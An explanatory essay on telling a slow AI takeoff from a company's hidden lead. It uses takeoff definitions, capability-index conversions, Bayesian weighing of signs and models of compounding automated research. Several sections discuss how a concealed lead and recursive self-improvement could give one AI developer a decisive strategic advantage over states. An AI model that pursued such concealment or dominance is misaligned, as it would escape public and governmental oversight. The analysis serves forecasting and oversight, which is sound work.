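# Telling a slow AI takeoff from a hidden lead by public signs

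## What slow takeoff and a hidden lead mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from today's AI to systems vastly more capable than any human. In a slow takeoff, the transition is gradual enough for the wider world to see and feel its stages. Products improve year by year, work changes, and governments have some time to respond. In a hidden lead, one company is far ahead of every rival but shows little of what it has. Outsiders judge the transition mostly by what AI companies release, and they would see the same thing in both cases, a series of public models that are each a little better than the last.

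The main companies are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), followed by xAI, Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Any of these companies can use a model to work on its own code and experiments, even if it never releases that model. This is called internal deployment. Outsiders compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020.

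### How fast

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, gives his three cases: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. Behind them is a simple equation:

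rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether people or machines supply it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. He expects it to rise faster past a point he calls crossover, where the AI does most of the work of improving itself. From then on the process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

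Grace doubts the argument, especially its assumption that rapid progress before crossover either becomes explosive by itself or brings crossover near. She gives the example of Google. If the company makes searching 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, it saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is negligible unless a tool does far more of its maker's work. For an AI company, it depends on the share of research that the company's own models do, so internal deployment matters in a way that it would not for most products.

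Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic growth instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists this test alongside Bostrom's definitions. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be an upheaval, and it could well count as moderate under Bostrom's definitions, which use calendar time. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word because "slow" in this debate means smooth, and a smooth takeoff might even take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

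In an exchange titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano works through a case near his line between slow and fast takeoff. He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output equals human output, because the total then rises from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit. With ordinary human growth added, the total slightly more than doubled, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when total output was only 1.5 times human output. No four-year doubling would have come before it, so the takeoff would count as fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano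 as the leading gradualist in this debate, yet he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018 and has since moved to 40–50%.

The economic test can miss hidden AI progress because world output responds to AI that people use. A model that runs only inside its maker's offices barely affects output, however capable it is, until the maker sells something that the model did or made. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Because this measure depends on what AI could do, a secret model counts as soon as it works. On Christiano's measure, it counts only once it affects the economy, so the two measures differ more when companies withhold more.

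### Who is ahead

How quickly AI improves is a separate question from who holds the most capable AI. Bostrom calls the extreme case of a lead a decisive strategic advantage, in which the holder has an edge, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala (2016), *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the term refers to the ability to dominate, whether or not the holder does so. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

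The threshold is hard to locate even with hindsight. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the next post in the reading group, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

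Takeoff speed affects the chance of such an advantage, but people disagree about how much. Bostrom expected machine intelligence to grow exponentially after crossover. He thought this raises the chance that the leading project gets a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast" (quoted in a 2020 chapter summary of *Superintelligence*), and that a head start of some months in reaching strong superintelligence might be enough. Christiano, commenting under Grace's post, agreed that very fast change could have this result, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if its kind of research capacity suddenly became what mattered. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019) argued against Christiano in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*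 that even a slow takeoff leaves room for a decisive lead.

A slow takeoff can, by definition, include a large lead, however likely that is. Suppose every company improves at the same steady rate and one of them is always a year ahead. The frontier advances smoothly and the economy grows smoothly after it, so the takeoff passes Christiano's test. If the leader releases only models that match those of its rivals, its lead won't show in its releases. A fast takeoff could also happen with no company in the lead, if several companies discovered the same powerful method in the same month.

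A hidden lead also isn't necessarily decisive. A company a year ahead might be able to take most of the market and still be much less powerful than a government.

### Two gaps and three worlds

Only the inter-company gap, the difference in capability between the best internal models of rival companies, measures a lead. The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best released one. People who suspect a hidden lead often confuse the two when they point to the strong models that companies keep to themselves.

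Take three invented companies, A, B and C. The best released model of each scores 160 on some scale of capability. That single public picture fits three quite different situations:

| World | Released (A, B, C) | Internal (A, B, C) | A's internal-public gap | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gradual | 160, 160, 160 | 162, 162, 162 | 2 | 0 |
| Common withholding | 160, 160, 160 | 174, 174, 174 | 14 | 0 |
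| Single hidden lead | 160, 160, 160 | 174, 162, 162 | 14 | 12 |

In the open gradual world, progress is gradual and released models show roughly where every company stands. The companies are level here for simplicity, but they could also be unequal, as long as their released models show which ones are behind. Under common withholding, every leading company holds back something much stronger than what it has released, and none is far ahead of the others. With a single hidden lead, one company is far ahead and conceals it.

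Company A looks the same from the inside under common withholding as it does with a single hidden lead. An employee who leaked the 174 would give outsiders good reason to drop the open gradual world, but no help in choosing between the other two. For that they would need to know what B and C have. The relation between the gaps is exact:

A's lead over B = (A's released score − B's released score) + (A's internal-public gap − B's internal-public gap)

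Outsiders can observe the first bracket. The second is the difference in how much the two companies hold back, so it can be zero even when both hold back a lot. In the table, it is 14 − 14 under common withholding and 14 − 2 with a single hidden lead. If A released everything it had, its hidden lead would move from the second bracket to the first.

Reality could fall between these three worlds. For instance, two companies might be level with each other and far ahead of everyone else. The worlds are reference points for testing signs. A sign is useful to the extent that it is more probable in one world than in another.

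### Turning months into capability

Evidence about the gaps usually comes as lengths of time, such as how many months a company used a model before releasing it or how many months later a rival matched it. Converting those months into a difference in capability requires a scale for capability and a rate of progress on that scale.

The most convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

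expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates C, D and α together using only benchmark results, not release dates or compute. It then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

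A model gets an ECI score only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so an unreleased model has none unless its maker publishes results or lets someone else test it. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. The online notes *Epoch AI* say that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because the internal and public data overlap too little.

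For the speed, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through each model that set a new high on release. Since September 2024, when OpenAI brought out the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, the best public score has risen by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models the rate was 6. The conversion is then a multiplication:

gap in points = lag in years × points per year

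When progress runs at 14 points a year, a three-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points. At double that pace, it is a gap of 7 points. Kokotajlo's review illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart, both accelerating. They stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. Conversely, a fixed gap in points represents less time as the pace rises, so 7 points is a six-month lead at 14 points a year and a three-month lead at 28.

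Epoch AI calls a bare ECI value "an abstract number", so it helps to convert points back into test scores. The same lag in points can produce a much larger score gap on one test than on another. For example, two ECI benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If a model would score 50% on both, the formula predicts that a model 3.5 points better would score about 68% on ARC-AGI and 57% on WeirdML, and that one 7 points better would score about 81% and 64%.

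A hidden lead can also be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is 6.4 points wide, nearly double the difference a three-month lag would make on the current trend.

The conversion also assumes that AI progress inside companies runs at the same rate as in released models, 14 points a year. That holds if companies keep models back for a constant time, because the public then sees the same progress later. But if the delay grows by four months every year, a year of releases covers only eight months of internal progress, and the internal rate is 21 points a year. Lags converted to points at the public rate would then be a third too small.

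*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no measure with units of equal size. Five points near 130 and five points near 160 may stand for quite different amounts of ability. This matters less for comparing models of similar strength than for comparing models across years. Rival companies' best models are usually similar in strength, unless one company has a hidden lead.

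## How to weigh signs that companies can control

If company A, one of the three invented companies above, releases nothing for six months, it may be hiding a large lead, but it may also be waiting for a safety review, or its latest training run may have failed. However suspicious the silence looks, it helps outsiders tell a hidden lead from a slow takeoff only if it is more probable in one case than in the other.

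### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the sign in one world ÷ probability of the sign in the other

Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how analysts at the CIA, the US foreign intelligence agency, tried it out on warnings of war. If foreign troops are twice as likely to gather at a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, their arrival has a ratio of 2. The rest is multiplication:

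revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, that company A has a hidden lead. Six months without a release has probability 0.6 if A has a hidden lead and 0.2 if it doesn't. Those six months are therefore three times as likely if A has a hidden lead, which triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

Now suppose that safety reviews are delaying every company. (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions a June executive order that asks companies to submit models voluntarily for such a review, with 30 days of testing before release.) The probability of six silent months if there is no hidden lead is then, say, 0.5. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the outsider's final estimate to about 12%, although A's behavior hasn't changed.

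"No hidden lead" also covers two worlds, the open gradual world and common withholding. Go back to the first calculation, and say that six silent months have probability 0.1 in the open gradual world and 0.5 under common withholding. If the outsider thinks the open gradual world three times as likely as common withholding, these average out to the same 0.2. The update then looks like this:

| World | Belief before | Probability of six silent months | Belief after |
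|---|---|---|---|
| Open gradual | 67.5% | 0.1 | 28% |
| Common withholding | 22.5% | 0.5 | 47% |
| Single hidden lead | 10% | 0.6 | 25% |

A hidden lead has become more likely, but common withholding is now the most likely of the three possibilities. The silence is good evidence against the open gradual world, with a likelihood ratio of 6, but it barely helps to distinguish a hidden lead from common withholding.

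Zlotnick describes the same problem in military warning. A large power threatens a small neighbour, moves troops to the border, and then invades. The troop movements were weak evidence of a coming invasion, though they look strong in hindsight. By the time they happened, the threats and military alerts had already persuaded analysts that the large power was at least applying heavy pressure, and a power that only wants to intimidate its neighbour moves troops too, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Outsiders who already believe that every leading company holds models back are in the same position when A goes quiet.

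People who start from a favourite hypothesis find plenty of evidence that fits it and overlook that most of it fits the other hypotheses too. To guard against this, the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) advises CIA analysts to make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then work along each row, asking how well that item fits every hypothesis. Heuer compares evidence that fits several hypotheses to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

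For AI companies, the exact figures matter less than whether a ratio is near 10 or near 1. An obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.2 or 0.4. Zlotnick reports that critics raised this at the time, and that defenders of the method replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, only less visibly.

### Signs with a common cause

Several weak signs can add up to a strong case. *Theorem for Prediction*, another CIA article, illustrates this with two boxes of poker chips, one 60% red and the other 40% red. A gambler draws from one of them without knowing which. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the redder box by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds are about 5 to 1, because eight of the reds cancel the blues and the other four give 1.5⁴, or about 5. After 56 red and 44 blue, there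 are 12 more reds than blues and the odds are about 130 to 1.

This works because the gambler puts each chip back, so every draw is independent of the one before. Signs from a single company are seldom independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A stops releasing models (a ratio of 3), publishes fewer papers (3) and keeps its staff away from conferences (2). If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 18, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, and the probability of a hidden lead is 67%. But one new security policy could produce all three signs. If it did, and the second and third signs add nothing to the first, the combined ratio is only 3 and the probability is 25%.

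The likelihood ratio for a second sign should take the first as given. The outsider should ask how much more probable a drop in publication is under a hidden lead than under a slow takeoff, given that A has already stopped releasing models. Many people skip this step. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many participants double-counted correlated signals, which made their beliefs swing too far. If five news stories about a secret model all rely on the same anonymous employee, the outsider should count them as one sign.

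Dependence between signs can also make them stronger evidence. Zlotnick notes that two items may be independent under one hypothesis and linked under another. If A, B and C all go silent in the same six months, that would take three separate accidents in the open gradual world, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Under common withholding, one shared cause could silence all three, with a probability of perhaps nearly 0.5. The joint silence is then strong evidence for common withholding, but it gives little support to the theory that A is ahead.

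### When the absence of a sign counts

Often there is no sign at all: no leak, no unexplained data centre, no inspector's report of a far stronger model. If finding such a thing would make a hidden lead more probable, then looking for it and not finding it has to make the lead less probable. The reason is an identity that *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models choose informative questions, uses in its scoring:

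p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Here p is the present belief, q is the chance that the sign appears, p₁ is the belief if it appears and p₀ is the belief if it doesn't. The present belief is an average of the two possible later beliefs, so if p₁ is higher than p, p₀ must be lower.

The absence of a sign counts more strongly against a hidden lead if the sign would probably have appeared had the lead existed. If an employee would leak word of a hidden lead with probability 0.5, and a false leak would occur with probability 0.01 if there were no lead, a period without leaks has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.99, and a belief of 10% falls to about 5%. If the company is good at keeping secrets and the chance of a leak is only 0.05, the absence of leaks is almost no evidence against a hidden lead, because the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.99 and the belief falls only to 9.6%.

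Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. India had reason to hide its preparations, because discovery would have brought international pressure to stop. An analyst therefore could not realistically have expected to see them. There are milder examples at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, the company finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Anyone who concluded from the lack of news in those months that OpenAI had nothing new was wrong.

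It would be just as wrong to treat missing evidence as a sign of a secret. In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a sign of an organised plot. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* answers that plotters might well delay their sabotage, but that people who aren't plotting are even more likely to commit none. Successful concealment can make an absence of signs almost as likely with a hidden lead as without one, but never more likely, so the absence is never evidence that a company is hiding a lead well.

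However, when a company that normally publishes papers and releases models stops doing so, outsiders can notice the gap, as they could with physics journals in wartime. Six months without a release is such a gap, so its ratio can exceed 1.

All of this depends on knowing the chance of detection. The philosopher Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is defensible if it means that absence typically isn't *objective* evidence, because the likelihoods behind it are not objective. A few measurements exist for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and to trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. If an outsider had a 15% chance of finding a given data centre, a failed search would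 have a likelihood ratio of 0.85, which would lower a 10% belief that the data centre exists to 8.6%. Even that overstates the evidence, because Epoch concentrated on sites large and visible enough to verify, and a company with something to hide would avoid building one.

People tend to neglect information they can't see. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which many participants formed their beliefs as if the information missing from their sample did not exist. Ranking companies by their released models alone can lead to the same mistake about the models they haven't released.

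### What a sign costs to fake

According to Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished in 1970 between signals, which anyone can easily send, and indices, which are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Heuer's sample table, on whether Iraq would retaliate for a US bombing in 1993, makes a similar distinction. It gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, since he might say anything regardless of his plans, but it counts longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents as evidence of a planned attack.

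Leaks become much weaker evidence if they are easy to fake. With the figures above, a leak has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50. If fake leaks also circulate half the time, whether or not there is a lead, the probability of hearing at least one leak becomes 0.75 with a hidden lead and 0.505 without one, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a forum post about AI companies speeding up their own research in secret, warns that the public might dismiss a true leak as hype. A commenter adds that a company could stage fake leaks to bring this about. Logs of a model at work, or a large volume of internal correspondence, would be harder to fake than a social media post.

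A company can easily hide a lead by releasing a model weaker than its best, but it can't release one stronger than its best. A good score on a fresh test run by outsiders therefore sets a minimum for the company's capability, but doesn't show how much more capable its best model might be.

A company can also give itself more to lose by breaking its word. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for not following through. Its examples include public commitments to test models, and accounting tools for the chips in a data centre. An executive risks little by telling an interviewer that the company isn't holding back a much better model, so the claim deserves more weight if the company has also agreed to let inspectors check it.

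A sign can be expensive to fake and still be uninformative. A large data centre is very expensive to fake, but all the leading companies build them, so the existence of one has a likelihood ratio near 1. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. The signs that are hardest to fake may therefore not reflect the work that matters most.

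### One company or several

Evidence about A alone, such as the leaked score of 174 in the earlier example, can't show that A is ahead of B and C. Comparing the companies is more informative because it cancels out the effects of causes they share. If safety reviews are holding everyone up, B and C should be late too. Suppose the probability that A goes silent while B and C keep releasing is 0.4 with a hidden lead and 0.05 under common withholding. The likelihood ratio is then 8, compared with 1.2 for A's silence alone. A also has less control over this sign because it doesn't decide when B and C release.

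A's silence could still have a cause specific to A other than a hidden lead. If its training run failed, A would go silent while its rivals carried on, but it would be behind them. To tell this from a hidden lead, outsiders need some sign of strength at A as well as the silence.

### Predictions written down in advance

Someone who suspects that company A has a hidden lead can fit almost any news to that suspicion. They can take a weak new model as a sign that A is hiding its best work, and a strong one as a sign that the lead is starting to show. Heuer recommends stating beforehand what would change your mind, which makes it harder to explain the result away later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise calls for concrete, observable triggers, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself.

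A good test here is a prediction with a date, a threshold and a probability for each of the three worlds, all written down before the event. Two examples, with invented probabilities and A as the possible leader:

| Prediction | Open gradual | Common withholding | Single hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a rival's new model beats A's best public one by 7 ECI points, A releases a match within a month | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
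| If A's new model beats its rivals' best public ones by 7 ECI points, a rival releases a match within a month | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Seven points is half a year of progress at the recent public rate, so a company that closes such a gap in a month probably had the model already. If A does so, the result favours each of the other two worlds over the open gradual world by 12 to 1, but doesn't distinguish between them. The second prediction does. A quick match by a rival favours common withholding over a hidden lead by 12 to 1, while no match favours a hidden lead by about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.4). The absence of a match is weaker evidence because rivals can also choose to wait.

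A dramatic test can be less useful than a modest one that is more likely to change the belief. Leaked documents might raise a belief in a hidden lead from 10% to 90%, but if the chance of getting them is 1%, the belief changes by only 1.6 percentage points on average, counting the small drop when nothing leaks. A less dramatic question with a one-in-four chance of raising the belief to 25%, and otherwise lowering it to 5%, changes it by 7.5 points on average.

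Results also go out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick remarks that even an analyst who believed these assurances should have trusted them less as the months passed, because governments change their minds. An inspection that finds the leading companies evenly matched in January is weaker evidence by June, and weaker still if AI research has sped up since.

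## Whether a lead could be both hidden and decisive

A hidden lead would be most dangerous if outsiders learned of it only when nobody could stop the company that held it. Five things would have to happen first:

1. The company gets ahead of its rivals.
2. Its AI speeds up its own research.
3. Rivals fail to catch up, whether by research, imitation or theft.
4. The company keeps its lead secret for long enough.
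5. The lead gives it power over everyone else, including states.

If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a 17% chance. The steps also affect each other. Secrecy makes imitation harder, so a company that hides its lead is more likely to keep it. But a company that uses its AI to gain power will probably reveal what the AI can do.

Some people who run AI companies take the argument seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to make smarter AI (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that once the pace of research depends only on the AI that does it, any gap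 between the leader and the rest grows ever faster, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

### The case from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump in capability. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in the faster transition. He put the chance of one project gaining such an advantage in that transition at 30% or more.

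Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. One reader answered that its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the oil and steel industries of 1910 could not have supplied them. Another pointed out that a great power is already a large part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match the whole. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés started with an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth and ruled the country three years later.

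Kokotajlo argues that a project could get years ahead of everyone by hoarding its discoveries, even if it did only a small part of the world's research. Every project can use public discoveries, but the leader can also use its own secret ones.

Christiano had two main objections, about trade and about compute. A company that refuses to sell its technology gives up money that would pay for more research, so it falls behind competitors that do sell. And if progress depends mostly on compute, a project with more compute than all the others combined would account for a large share of the world's spending, making it more like a coalition of states than a company. He also expected the rest of the world to keep sharing technology through ordinary trade, which would put anyone who hoarded it at a disadvantage. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and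 that this would take less time as progress sped up.

Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies can support a project for years without profit, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind. He also thought one company could keep secrets from the world more easily than the world could keep secrets from it. But he accepted that if the economy grew very fast, investors who could afford one year's research might be unable to afford the next year's. A commenter gave a better answer to the objection about trade by suggesting that a company can sell the use of its technology without showing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies already do this when they charge for access to a model that runs on their own computers. They could sell access to a weaker model and keep the best one for research.

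Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, he writes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If A has 100 more ideas than B, and B gains 100 ideas a year, A is a year ahead. If public research then speeds up so that B gains 1,000 ideas a year, and A's lead grows to 200 ideas, B needs only about ten weeks to cover it. When 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

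Kokotajlo still made one exception: if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. His correction also matters less if power depends on how much better the leader's technology is, rather than on how long rivals would take to match it. When a commenter raised this possibility, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe".

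### Compounding and leakage

A simple model with invented numbers shows how research speed and leaks affect a lead. Suppose company A starts three months ahead of company B and then doubles its research speed for a year, while B continues at the pace from before AI sped up research. Measured at that old pace, A makes 24 months of progress and B makes 12, so A's lead grows from 3 months to 15.

Now suppose that B recovers three quarters of A's extra progress through leaks and imitation. Of the 12 extra months A keeps only 3, and its lead is 6 months. In general:

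lead after = lead before + (A's speed − B's speed) × months × (1 − share recovered)

| A's speed | B's speed | Share B recovers | A's lead after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Time B needs to cover it at its own speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | 15 | 15 months |
| 2 | 1 | three quarters | 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | none | 9 | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 | none | 3 | 1.5 months |

At the recent public rate of progress, a 15-month lead is 17.5 ECI points. The last row could describe a case where both companies withhold strong models and use them internally to speed up their research. The lead widens only if the leader moves faster than the other company, so outsiders can't infer much from evidence that A's research has accelerated until they know whether B's has too.

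A fixed share is a crude way to describe leakage. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI research, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap every month, in addition to its own progress. With A at double speed and B at the old speed:

monthly change in the lead = 1 month − (fraction closed × lead)

If B closes 10% of the gap each month, the lead levels off at 10 months however long A keeps going, because B is then recovering a month of progress every month. At 25%, it levels off at 4 months. A can keep extending its lead only if its speed advantage also keeps growing or if it reduces the leaks.

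*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that advantages in AI erode quickly, partly because more efficient methods make it cheaper to build a given model. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies automated AI research, adds that a follower could overtake the leader by using the leader's product. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

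This works only if the rival can use GPT-8. People replying to Whitfill expected the leader to run its best model internally and release a much weaker one, or to limit how much outsiders could use it. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on it. The fast-follower objection is therefore strongest when progress is gradual and public, and weakest when a lead is hidden, unless a rival steals the model.

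### How far automated research compounds

In the table, A's speed stays at 2. The dominance doctrine assumes that it keeps rising, because each better model is also a better researcher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence for this. Their authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The mechanism is a race between two effects. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but new ideas get harder to find. With all AI research automated, compute fixed and no other bottleneck, they write the growth of software quality as:

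growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

Historical estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes about 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

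With the same figures, a small lead in time can become a large lead in software. Suppose A automates its research three months before B, B then follows exactly the same path, and nothing leaks. When B starts, A's software is about 1.6 times as good. When A finishes its ninth doubling, B has finished only its fifth, and A's software is about 15 times as good, although B is still just three months behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives this kind of widening gap as a reason to expect the winner to take all.

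The estimates of r are weak evidence, however. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, where the acceleration would die out. Chan and colleagues also note that compute grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have come from more chips. In that case, the true r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise them.

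Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. If efficiency rises alone, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, and if capability rises alone, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

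Research sustains its own acceleration only if the returns to capability and to efficiency are both above 1. Tadepalli's best estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the acceleration. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only sample from the range of published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates disagree most about it, by a factor of ten.

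Compute could stop the acceleration in another way, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data from Whitfill and Wu's work suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. If they do, a company couldn't compound its lead for long without more chips, which are harder to hide than ideas.

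Time is also a limit. Ord defines the generation time as the time one AI takes to produce a better one. He shows that, however large each improvement is, capability can't grow toward infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If every improvement needed a large training run, which can take three months or more, there could be only about four generations a year, and a three-month lead would be one generation. Companies could go faster by improving a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how much they could gain this way.

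The compounding could also be much slower. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. This assumes that compute and algorithms keep growing at current rates. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation were not yet large enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

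### Who would know

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted that the first company to build AGI would keep it secret for some months while using it to build still more powerful systems. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few research teams would know. He guessed that companies already had frontier capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them, and he expected that delay to grow. The companies would fear a public backlash, faster competition and governments that might shut them down.

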